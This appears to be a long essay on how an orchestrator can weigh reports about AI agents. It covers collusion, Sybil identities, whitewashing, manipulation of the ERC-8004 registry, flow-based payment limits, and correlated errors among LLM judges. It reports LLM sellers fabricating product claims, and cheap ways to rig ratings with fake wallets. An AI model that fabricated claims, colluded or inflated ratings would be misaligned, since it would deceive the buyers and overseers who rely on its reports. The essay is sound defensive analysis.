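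| Benchmark | No attack: best other | No attack: MiniRep | Attack: best other | Attack: MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| HumanEval Pro (programming) | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| GoEmotions (exact emotion labels) | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |

On mathematics, MiniRep led by 7.5 points without an attack and by 7.6 points with one. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from recognising good answers, which helps whether or not any agent is lying. Zhang and colleagues also highlight eight programming tests in which agents behaved honestly at first and then attacked. MiniRep beat the best competitor by one to three points in five tests, tied in two and lost by three points in one. With 100 tasks, differences this small could be due to chance.

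The experiment reused stored answers without any debate, so malicious agents couldn't persuade honest ones to change their answers. Liars never made up more than 30 per cent of the group, and Cairn's results suggest that the hard cases begin when they make up about half. The approach is easier to apply to answers than to reports about other agents. A small model can check a mathematical argument, but it cannot tell from B's message whether B saw 18 correct reviews. O would need logs of those reviews to check.

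### Making honesty pay

O could also try to make lying unprofitable. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (July 2026) studied this problem in a simulated market where language models wrote product listings and often invented features to win sales. Even when told to be honest, models under competitive pressure made up 63 to 80 per cent of the claims they added. The platform could not check the claims and received only complaints, but some misled buyers never complained and some satisfied buyers complained by mistake.

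Their penalty, CARP, lowers a seller's reputation r after each round by

c · (1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)

D is the complaint rate, and c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ allows for the complaints that even an honest seller would receive. It was 0.075, with mistaken complaints at about 5 per cent. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations, because buyers check their claims less. With λ = 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero for the same excess complaints. In ordinary beta reputation, by contrast, a long good record dilutes new complaints. The harsher penalty would directly discourage sellers from betraying trust they have earned.

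CARP gave buyers and honest sellers the best combined outcome with all four models tested. Honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 96 per cent under beta reputation. The penalty alone protected buyers mainly by reducing dishonest sellers' sales, and hardly changed how much the models fabricated. Fabrication fell substantially only when the system also followed a drop in score with a note prompting the model to reconsider what it had changed. Keeping that note in place for later rounds reduced fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 in the other two. An AI reporter might similarly fail to connect its loss of influence with its own lies unless someone designs it to.

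Yang and colleagues left colluding sellers to future work. Colluding buyers would also be a serious problem, since complaints count as evidence for the penalty. If 5 per cent of other buyers complain by mistake, a group of about 2.6 per cent of all buyers could push an honest seller over the 0.075 threshold by always complaining.

O might instead pay a reporter whenever its verdict on an agent matches that of another randomly chosen reporter. Suppose 80 per cent of agents are good and an honest reporter judges an agent correctly 90 per cent of the time. Two honest reporters then match 82 per cent of the time. Colluders that praise everyone always match each other, and match an honest reporter 74 per cent of the time. Once colluders make up about 24 per cent of reporters, praising everyone earns more than reporting honestly.

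A better rule takes how often two reporters agree about the same agent and subtracts how often they agree about different agents. Praising everyone then earns nothing, because the two rates are equal. Honest pairs still earn about 0.82 − 0.62 = 0.20. But colluders can agree to praise agents whose names begin with A to M and criticise the rest. If half of all names fall in each group, they always agree about the same agent and agree about different agents half the time, which earns them 0.5. Any rule that rewards only patterns of agreement has this weakness, because colluders can base their reports on something easier to observe than an agent's real quality.

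O can disrupt the collusion by checking some reports itself. If O checks one in ten at random and B gains g from each lie, B must lose more than 10g each time it is caught to deter it from lying. O could require B to put down a deposit of that size. The value of future business might serve instead, but only if B expects enough of it to outweigh the gain from one large betrayal.

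## Sybil identities and agents that start afresh

The colluders B and C were separate agents, and each had to earn its eight confirmed reports. X's developer could avoid that work by registering 20 new agents under different names and having them all praise X. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) described this kind of forgery, in which one party poses as many separate parties. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman said to have many personalities.

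### Why identities are cheap

O knows a remote agent only through its messages. Without a trusted authority to consult, O can test whether two identities belong to different parties only by setting a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. Douceur proves four limits on such tests:

- A party with 100 times the computing power of the weakest legitimate agent can pass as 100 agents.
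- If O tests identities one after another, even a weak attacker can pass as any number of agents, because it can reuse the same computer for each test.
- If O accepts any agent that three accepted agents vouch for, an attacker with three accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes.
- If honest agents run their tests at different times, a weak attacker can show a different identity to each group of them. With 100 honest agents and a rule of three vouchers, it could obtain 33 identities.

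He concludes that without a central authority the attack is always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

Those assumptions are especially unrealistic for AI agents. A developer can copy an agent's configuration, generate new cryptographic keys, and run a thousand identities from one program that calls one language model. The model can give each identity its own writing style, so O can't count on spotting repeated wording. Legitimate agents also differ enormously in computing resources, so a puzzle that takes a hobbyist's laptop a minute would hardly slow down a company with a data centre.

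### Whitewashing and what newcomers pay for it

When identities are easy to create, an agent can also abandon one with a bad record and return under a new one. This is called whitewashing. If X has two successes and eight failures, O's estimate for it is 0.25. Under a new name, X starts again at the base rate of 0.5.

A dishonest reporter gains more slowly from starting afresh, because under the 2001 discounting rule a new reporter has no influence. But it can still regain influence faster under a new name than under its old one. With eight confirmed and ten refuted reports, a reporter can pass on at most 1.3 units of evidence about any agent, and two more confirmed reports would raise that limit to 1.7. A new identity with two confirmed reports can pass on up to 2 units.

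An agent can protect its record further by spreading it over several identities in advance. One identity with 20 confirmed reports can pass on at most 20 units, and 20 identities with one confirmed report each can together pass on the same amount. After one refuted lie, the single identity's limit falls to 13.3 units, while the group's total falls only to 19.7.

O can discourage whitewashing by starting newcomers at a low base rate, but honest newcomers then need more successful trials to earn trust. Suppose 100 good agents arrive, each with a success rate of 0.9, along with 50 bad ones with a success rate of 0.2. Their average success rate is 67 per cent, and if O uses that as the base rate, two successful trials raise its estimate of a newcomer above 0.8. If each bad agent instead appears under four names in turn, the average falls to 43 per cent, and a good newcomer needs four successful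 trials to pass 0.8.

According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found in their work on cheap pseudonyms that communities must distrust newcomers, which is inefficient, unless pseudonyms are free but unreplaceable. They showed how to build such pseudonyms with standard cryptography. For example, an issuer could check that a party has not applied before and then sign its pseudonym without seeing it. The party would stay anonymous but could not get a second name in the same community.

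When agents can replace their names, an entry requirement can at least fall mostly on those who keep doing so. If O asks every newcomer for five unpaid reviews, an honest agent that goes on to do 500 paid ones does about 1 per cent of its work unpaid. An agent that starts again under a new name each time O drops it after five paid reviews does half its work unpaid.

An honest developer also needs a fresh start sometimes, for example after replacing the model behind X, but a whitewasher could ask for one after every failure. O could keep the developer's whole history and use it to set the base rate for each new version, so that a developer whose last three versions failed would not start at 0.5 again.

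### Twenty strangers praise X

Suppose X's developer creates 20 agents that each report (0.9, 0, 0.1) for X. O has no record of any of them, so the 2001 rule gives their reports no weight, just as it would a single stranger's report, and O's estimate stays at 0.5.

Under the probability-based rule with a base rate of 0.5 for strangers, each report adds 1.64 units of evidence. Twenty reports add about 33 units and raise O's estimate for X to 0.97. O would be more confident in X than if it had watched 18 correct reviews itself.

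Lowering the base rate for strangers only delays this. With a base rate of a, each report still adds 2·0.9a/(1 − 0.9a) units, so the total grows in proportion to the number of identities. The table keeps O's base rate for X itself at 0.5.

| Base rate for strangers | Evidence from 20 strangers | Estimate for X | Strangers needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.7 units | 0.97 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.74 | 191 |
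| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 991 |

At ten cents each, even the identities in the last row would cost the developer only about $99. Any fixed base rate above zero has the same weakness.

O could keep the probability-based rule and still be safe by treating all strangers as one source. It would fuse their 360 claimed successes first, then discount the total once. With a base rate of 0.5, the strangers could then contribute a total of at most 2 units of evidence, and the estimate for X could not exceed 0.75. However, 20 honest strangers with separate experience would also count as one source.

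The 2001 rule also has a gap, because O has to give newcomers some way to earn trust. Suppose the 20 identities all report that a well-known agent is reliable, and O confirms it with one check. If O credits every identity that made the report, each has one confirmed report, and together their praise for X is worth about 17 units, which raises the estimate for X to 0.95. O can close most of this gap by crediting only the first agent to make a given report and giving no credit for reports that anyone could have guessed.

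### Twenty fake agents behind B

The fake agents could also approach B, which O does trust. Suppose each does good work for B until B trusts it fully, and all 20 then tell B that X completed 18 reviews correctly. B is honest and passes the reports on to O.

If O discounts along each path separately, it gets 20 opinions of (0.72, 0, 0.28). Fusing these gives a belief of 0.98 and a projected probability of 0.99, so O would accept a possible loss of about 104 times the gain. If O instead fuses the 20 reports first and then discounts once by its trust in B, the belief is 0.796 and the projected probability is 0.90, so O would accept a possible loss of only about nine times the gain. With this second method, belief cannot exceed 0.8 however many fake agents the developer adds, because all the reports depend on B's judgement. Scaling evidence, as Škorić and colleagues propose, would not help here,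 because O would accept 0.8 × 360 = 288 units of evidence in either order.

The developer can do better by deceiving other agents as well. If C has the same record as B and also falls for the fake agents, O could receive up to 8 units through each, or 16 in total. The limit now depends on how many honest agents the developer deceives and how much O trusts them, rather than on the number of fake identities. To apply this limit, O has to know which intermediary each report came through.

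An earlier voting system, described in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009), used the same idea. It limits the number of bogus votes to the number of "attack edges", the links between honest users and the attacker's identities.

### Which scores can resist Sybils

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, prove that this kind of protection is impossible for a whole class of scores. A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and treats no agent as special. They show that no symmetric function is sybilproof, meaning that some agent can always improve its standing by creating identities. (A function that gave every agent the same score would be immune, but useless.)

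The proof works by copying the network. Suppose 200 agents rate each other, B has the highest score, and X has one of the lowest. X's developer creates 200 fake agents, one for each real agent, and has them rate each other exactly as the real ones do. The real and fake halves of the network now have the same structure, so a symmetric function must give B and its fake copy the same score. X's developer now controls an agent tied for first place. With nine such copies of the network, nine of the ten highest-scoring agents would be fake.

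The attack fails if the score is calculated from a particular agent's position in the network. O knows which agents it has dealt with itself, and none of them are in the fake half. Cheng and Friedman describe a family of asymmetric functions, based on paths and flows through the network, and give conditions under which they are sybilproof. As the case of B shows, one requirement is that dividing one route into several parallel routes must not raise the score. Discounting path by path violates this requirement.

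This result also explains why EigenTrust needs the agents that its designers chose in advance as trustworthy. Without them, EigenTrust would be symmetric and open to the copying attack. A better formula cannot fix a global score that starts without such agents.

Starting from O's own position is necessary but doesn't guarantee safety. *MeritRank* (2022) examines three kinds of score that earlier work had reported as Sybil tolerant, including a version of Google's PageRank calculated from one user's viewpoint, and finds them vulnerable under its own definition. It then tries to limit what an attacker can gain rather than prevent attacks altogether. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for networks whose members do work for one another.

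Other defences, such as SybilGuard and SybilRank, look for groups of fake agents by taking short random walks from honest ones. They assume that honest agents are well connected to each other and have few links to fake ones. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* notes later work showing that attacks at the edge of the network defeat such methods. A new honest agent with only one or two links would also look much like a fake one.

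### Limiting losses with maximum flow

Maximum flow treats trust as the capacity of a pipe. Suppose O extends $100 of trust to B, and B extends $50 to the fake agents. At most $50 can flow from O through B to X, even if the fake agents extend millions to each other. The total capacity of any set of pipes that separates O from X limits the flow between them, and adding pipes beyond that set doesn't raise the limit.

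Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, published in October 2026, apply this to payments between AI agents. AgentValve is a blockchain program that approves a payment only if it fits within the available trust:

1. The buyer finds one or more routes of trust to the seller with enough spare capacity for the whole payment.
2. The program checks the routes, transfers the money and reserves that capacity, so that no other payment can use it.
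3. If the buyer is satisfied, the program releases the capacity and adds direct trust from buyer to seller equal to the payment. If the buyer complains, the reserved capacity disappears permanently. If the buyer gives neutral feedback or does not respond in time, the program releases the capacity and adds nothing.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the money honest agents have at risk at any moment cannot exceed the total trust that honest agents extend to dishonest ones, regardless of the number of fake identities. They also limit the damage from a second attack, in which a malicious buyer complains about good work to destroy honest agents' capacity. If routes have at most H links, the buyer can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of capacity for every dollar it has paid to honest agents.

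These guarantees assume that the TrustRoots (the agents who supply the initial trust) are honest, that the blockchain is secure, and that honest buyers give feedback in time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the program on a trust network of 1,055 participants and 1,628 links, built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They treated five regions of the network in turn as hostile and added up to 10,000 fake identities to each. The money at risk stayed at the original limit, but under two global scores used for comparison, it rose in proportion to the number of identities. The test confirms that the program works as designed but gives little evidence about how attackers behave, because the proof already implies that the limit holds and the comparison scores had no limit built in.

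The tests of ordinary use are more informative. In the Ethereum network, 44 per cent of sampled payments had too little trust behind them to be approved by any route. Even with generous limits of ten links per route and eight routes per payment, AgentValve approved only half. In a dense artificial network of 8,192 agents, it approved every payment. The system therefore blocks the most legitimate trade in young markets, where agents know least about each other. Approving a simple payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21, which is small for a $50 security review but several times the price of a one-cent data request.

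The limit applies only at a given moment, so losses can still add up over time. A patient seller can do $50 of good work, receive $50 of new trust, and then cheat buyers of $50. If buyers don't notice the fault before the deadline, the program restores the capacity and the seller can cheat them again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It matters for code review because a missed bug may stay hidden for months.

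AgentValve also does not estimate whether X will review code correctly. O could use AgentValve to limit how much it can lose and subjective logic to estimate how likely a loss is.

### ERC-8004, a public registry of AI agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries on which anyone can list an AI agent and rate others. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders. Only 3 per cent on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

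The registry forbids an agent's owner or operator to rate that agent. But the owner can open another wallet (a blockchain account) and rate the agent from there. A new wallet needs money for transaction fees, which can be traced. Xiong and colleagues identified who first funded each reviewer's wallet and followed the chain of first funders back to its origin. They flagged reviewers that shared an origin, even on different blockchains, and recalculated each agent's score without them.

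| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On Ethereum, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points among agents that also had other ratings. On BNB Smart Chain they lowered scores by 9 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. On those last two chains, the score changes mattered less than the fact that most agents had only flagged ratings.

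Shared funding suggests coordination but does not prove it. A cryptocurrency exchange can pay many unrelated customers from one account, and a platform might give all its users a small starting balance. Xiong and colleagues exclude funding from smart contracts for a similar reason, and call the groups candidates for coordinated campaigns. The percentages are best read as the share of reviewers whose independence is in doubt.

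Some groups behave in ways that make an innocent explanation less likely. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewers that wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings there. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each gave ten ratings of 100, and 79 of them were never active again. The funding test excludes contracts, so it would not have linked these wallets through their funder. It can therefore miss coordination as well as overstate it.

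Manipulation is cheap partly because the registry's built-in summary is a plain mean. To raise an agent with n ratings and a mean of m to a target τ, an attacker needs

k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings and a mean of 85 needs five to reach 90. For the median agent on each blockchain, one is enough. On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of that rating.

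The formula assumes that ratings are at most 100, but the registry accepts far larger and smaller numbers. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

These weaknesses come from the registry's use of a mean and do not carry over directly to subjective logic. One rating of 100 gives an unrated agent a perfect mean, whereas in subjective logic one success gives it a projected probability of 0.67. Under the 2001 discounting rule, a rating from an unknown wallet would have no effect. But if O counted ratings as its own observations, eighty new wallets that each reported one success for X would raise O's estimate to 0.99. The ERC-8004 specification warns against using unfiltered ratings and states that others are expected to build systems that judge reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such system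 existed yet.

The study is also weak evidence about AI agents as reporters. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, analysed the Ethereum registry up to 9 June 2026 and found that ordinary accounts wrote most of the ratings and that agents rarely rated each other. About 95 per cent of the agents had no ratings. Some of those ordinary accounts may belong to software, and agents may judge each other without leaving a public record.

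### What the remedies cost newcomers

One remedy is a stake, the same kind of deposit that can deter colluders. It works well with a low base rate for strangers. At a base rate of 0.01, an attacker needs 991 identities to raise O's estimate for X to 0.95, and a $5 deposit from each would tie up $4,955. O must still check some reports. It also needs a fair way to settle disputes, or attackers could make honest reporters lose their deposits through false accusations.

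AgentValve charges new sellers a nonrefundable fee. A seller that wants to accept a first payment of $5 must give up $5. This prevents fake sellers from getting starting trust for free, but it also takes an honest seller's entire first sale. Even $5 may be a lot for a small developer, since it is about seven times what the median paid agent on Base had received.

Verified identity deals with both Sybils and whitewashing. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, but notes that it relies on a central authority to ensure nobody receives two certificates. For AI agents, the authority would have to certify the person or company behind them, since one operator may have good reasons to run hundreds. O could then treat all of one operator's agents as a single reporter, so 20 of them could contribute no more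 evidence than one.

Certification excludes newcomers who lack the right documents or have good reason to stay anonymous. How well it limits Sybil identities depends on how hard certificates are to get. Someone who can register ten companies cheaply, or pay ten people to lend their names, can still get ten certified identities. A certificate also shows only who is responsible for an agent, so O still has to learn whether the agent's reports are accurate.

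The third remedy is to count a report only if the reporter paid for the work it describes. Payment alone proves little, because X's developer can pay X through fake customers and get the money back. On ERC-8004, reviewers could also attach payment details that nobody checked. On Base, 92.6 per cent of ratings with such details came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without them.

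Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, count payments to sellers that the attacker does not control. Suppose a buyer O is judging the attacker's seller, X. If O has bought from seller S, and another buyer has paid both S and X, that buyer links O to X. A fake buyer can create the same link only by paying S real money. They prove that X's rating cannot exceed the total that its fake buyers spend with O's known sellers, however many fake buyers there are. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of those sellers and that no honest buyer has paid X.

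They tested this on x402, a payment system for AI agents, with records of 66 million payments worth $6.1 million. For 813 buyers, they tried to predict which new seller each would pay next and calculated what an attacker would have to spend to rank first for every buyer.

| Method | Correct first choice | Cost of first place for all buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Count all buyers of each seller | 3.7% | $217,539 |
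| Count buyers that share a seller with O | 23.2% | $358 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Maximum flow with extra capacity for shared buyers | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The last method predicts almost as well as counting shared buyers and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. Plain maximum flow ranks sellers poorly because many reach the same limit and tie, so it is better suited to capping losses than to choosing between agents. A targeted attack is still cheap. Ranking first for the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, would cost an attacker $291. The attacker also receives whatever it buys with that money, which may offset some of the cost.

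A correct prediction here means that the buyer chose that seller, but the data do not show whether the work was good. More than half of buyer-seller pairs had only one payment between them, so many buyers may have tried a seller once and been disappointed. O would need its own checks to turn such payments into evidence of success or failure.

Payment records also don't help newcomers. A seller has no rating until a buyer linked to O has paid it, and a new buyer has no links. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list, but the first step then depends on the central authority again.

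O can set aside a few low-risk tasks so that agents without a record can build one, but fake identities can crowd out the honest applicants. Suppose O runs ten trials a week and chooses at random among 1,000 applicants, of which 990 belong to one developer. Each honest applicant would wait 100 weeks on average. A $1 application fee would cost each honest agent $1, while the developer would have to pay $990 to keep getting 99% of the places.

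## Reports from agents with a shared training origin

Verified identities and deposits protect O against agents that lie and against one party posing as many agents, but not against nine honest agents, each with a different owner, that all make the same mistake about X.

Suppose X often misses race conditions, bugs that appear only when two parts of a program change the same data at the same time. B and C belong to different companies, have never communicated, and have each watched X review a different set of 18 programs. Their developers adapted both from the same general-purpose base model, which also rarely detects race conditions. B and C therefore count X's review as correct when it approves a program that contains one. Each honestly reports 18 successes, and O treats the second report as corroboration of the first.

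Agents can acquire a shared weakness in other ways. Their base models may have learned from the same public code, including its mistakes. Their developers may also have trained them on answers from the same larger "teacher" model, or taught them to grade from the same examples. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the scores of 13 AI judges had an average correlation of 0.71 on a data set whose reference labels came from GPT-4, compared with 0.49 on two sets that people had labelled. Shared grading habits are a plausible reason, although good judges' scores should correlate somewhat anyway, because they all depend on the quality of the answers.

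Jøsang and colleagues illustrate the problem with Alice, who asks several friends whether tomorrow will be sunny. If they all say yes because they saw the same forecast, she should be no more confident than if she had asked one. Alice's friends could tell her which forecast they saw, but B and C can't tell O the source of a blind spot they don't know they have. The trust graph doesn't show that shared source either, because neither agent repeats the other's report, and a certificate of ownership doesn't show which model an agent runs on.

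O's record of B may contain the same mistake. If O also runs on that base model and confirmed B's eight earlier reports by reading the reviews itself, it may have judged B's errors to be correct.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026) measured how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, every judge decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. By that standard, individual judges were wrong 28 to 36 per cent of the time.

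Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. It is 0 if the two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if both err on exactly the same items. The mean was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. In a simulation where judges with the same error patterns voted independently, the majority was right about 94 per cent of the time. Some questions are harder for every judge, which explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the gap. On two further sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

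All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and they were wrong on 29 of them (9.1 per cent). If the judges had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent of unanimous items.

More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the result from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent, while a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone lowered it to 70.7 per cent. Across four data sets, the best stable method closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent voting. A method that also used the correlations between judges closed 21 per cent of the gap on one set but did worse than a simple majority on another.

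Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. With only the best judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93. Going from nine judges to seven would by itself have lowered it to about 2.09. The rest of the fall occurred because the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items.

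Kohli estimates that ten people would have been worth four to six independent votes on the same questions. In that estimate, each person's answer is drawn independently for a given question, so the correlation arises only because some questions are hard for everyone. The models' errors overlap much more than that. Ambiguous questions aren't the main cause of the extra overlap, because the models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on questions where at least 80 per cent of people agreed.

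### The effective number of reporters

The effective number comes from comparing the error of a correlated group's average with that of an independent group's. Suppose k reporters each estimate X's success rate with an error of variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors has variance

kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²

because there are k(k − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρσ². Dividing the sum by k gives the average, and divides the variance by k²:

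σ²·[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k

The average of n independent reporters would have an error variance of σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula in 1965 for surveys whose respondents resemble one another. With ρ = 0.391, nine reporters count as 9/4.128 = 2.18 independent reporters. A hundred would count as 2.52, and the total could not exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.56, however many reporters were added.

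Suppose nine agents with records like B's each report to O 18 successes for X. Each discounted report is then (0.72, 0, 0.28). Cumulative fusion gives O 46.3 units of evidence and a belief of 0.96. If O counts the nine agents as 2.18 reporters, it gets 11.2 units and a belief of 0.85. Averaging leaves belief at 0.72. The projected probabilities are 0.98, 0.92 and 0.86, so O could accept a loss of about 47, 12 or 6 times the gain from a correct review, respectively.

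These figures are illustrative, because the correlation on test questions is only a proxy for the correlation between reports about X. Kohli's judges all answered the same questions, whereas the nine agents watched X review different programs. Some of their mistakes would be unrelated and would largely cancel over 18 reviews each, but a shared failure to notice race conditions would not. The correlation for reports about X could therefore be higher or lower than 0.391, and O can measure it only by checking many reports from the same agents against known results. Kohli also warns that the overlap may differ for code review.

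### Larger and newer panels

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the leaderboard with 71 models, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. On the leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guesses. Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong answers seem plausible to everyone, but the differences between pairs of models are informative.

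On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and a shared architecture raised it by about 8. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models, while a shared developer added only 2 points. An orchestrator that selects the most accurate reporters may therefore select reporters with the same weaknesses.

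Outsiders cannot always tell which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same three collections of sentence questions as Kohli but newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Its 32 judges were worth 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) gives a similar figure for 21 judge configurations that checked product labels for online shops. The table compares the panels, and the correlations for the 32 judges are calculated from their effective votes.

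| Panel | Task | Mean error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, 9 models | Sentence questions, three sets | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Kohli, 9 models | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 configurations | Product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues, 32 models | Sentence questions, three sets | 0.43–0.49 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Li and colleagues, 32 models | Toxic comments | 0.58 | 1.7 |

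The newer models' errors overlap more on the sentence questions, but this doesn't prove that models are becoming more alike, because the larger panel includes up to five models from one company, while Kohli's panel has at most two. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members.

The effective number depends on what the panel is for. Li and colleagues compared the 32 judges' mix of answers with the mix that people gave, and found that the judges were as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. They estimate that no number of additional judges of the same kind would raise this above about four.

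Replacing judges helped more than adding them. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two in each. This increased a measure of the panel's diversity by 25 to 56 per cent and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. However, they chose and tested the panels on the same questions, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

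### Graders that resemble the agent they grade

A reporter may also be related to X itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges who were not shown the right answers decided whether 39 models had answered questions correctly. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B 51 per cent.

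Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. This can happen without favouritism, because a judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used one model's answers to grade the others. The judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially related ones, and underrated those that were more accurate.

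Graders can also prefer the style of related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families choose between pairs of answers, and no judge graded its own answers. A judge might favour its relatives because their answers are better, so the study compared how different judges treated the same family. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. Judges could predict answers from their own family more easily, word by word, and accounting for this reduced the measured preference by 61 per cent.

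More recent evidence suggests that such biases are common but not universal. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical questions, judges ranked their own family's answers, including their own, an average of 1.27 places higher in rankings of eight than other judges did. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five of six judges favoured their own answers and the sixth was close to neutral. O should therefore measure each grader's bias instead of assuming it exists.

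This kind of bias can make O's correction for a grader's error rates inaccurate. Suppose B passes 95 per cent of correct reviews and, for most agents, 30 per cent of faulty ones. 80 per cent of X's reviews are correct, but B shares X's blind spots and passes 60 per cent of X's faulty reviews. B therefore passes 88 per cent of X's reviews overall. If O applies B's usual error rates, it will estimate that 89 per cent of X's reviews are correct. Eight confirmed reports about unrelated agents would not reveal this bias. O should keep a separate record of B's reports about agents related to B, and give those reports little weight until it has checked some of them.

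### What agreement cannot reveal

The effective number uses only the average correlation between pairs of reporters. O also needs to know how often all the reporters are wrong together, because in those cases every answer O could choose is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that with three or more models, no statistic about pairs can determine this rate.

Reporters' error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them are wrong together. Suppose each of three reporters misjudges 20 per cent of agents, and any two of them both misjudge 4 per cent, as they would if their errors were independent. If all three reporters' errors are fully independent, all three misjudge the same agent in 0.8 per cent of cases. But that figure would be 4 per cent if the third reporter were always wrong when the other two are, and zero if it were always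 right in those cases.

Chen then tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2 per cent, although a figure based on 17 problems is rough. A standard statistical model that reproduced the correlation between every pair predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2.3 per cent. On multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was right every time, but when Chen removed the answer choices, every model failed on 10 of 79 questions. An agent looking for an unknown bug has no answer choices either, so O should expect some bugs that every available agent misses.

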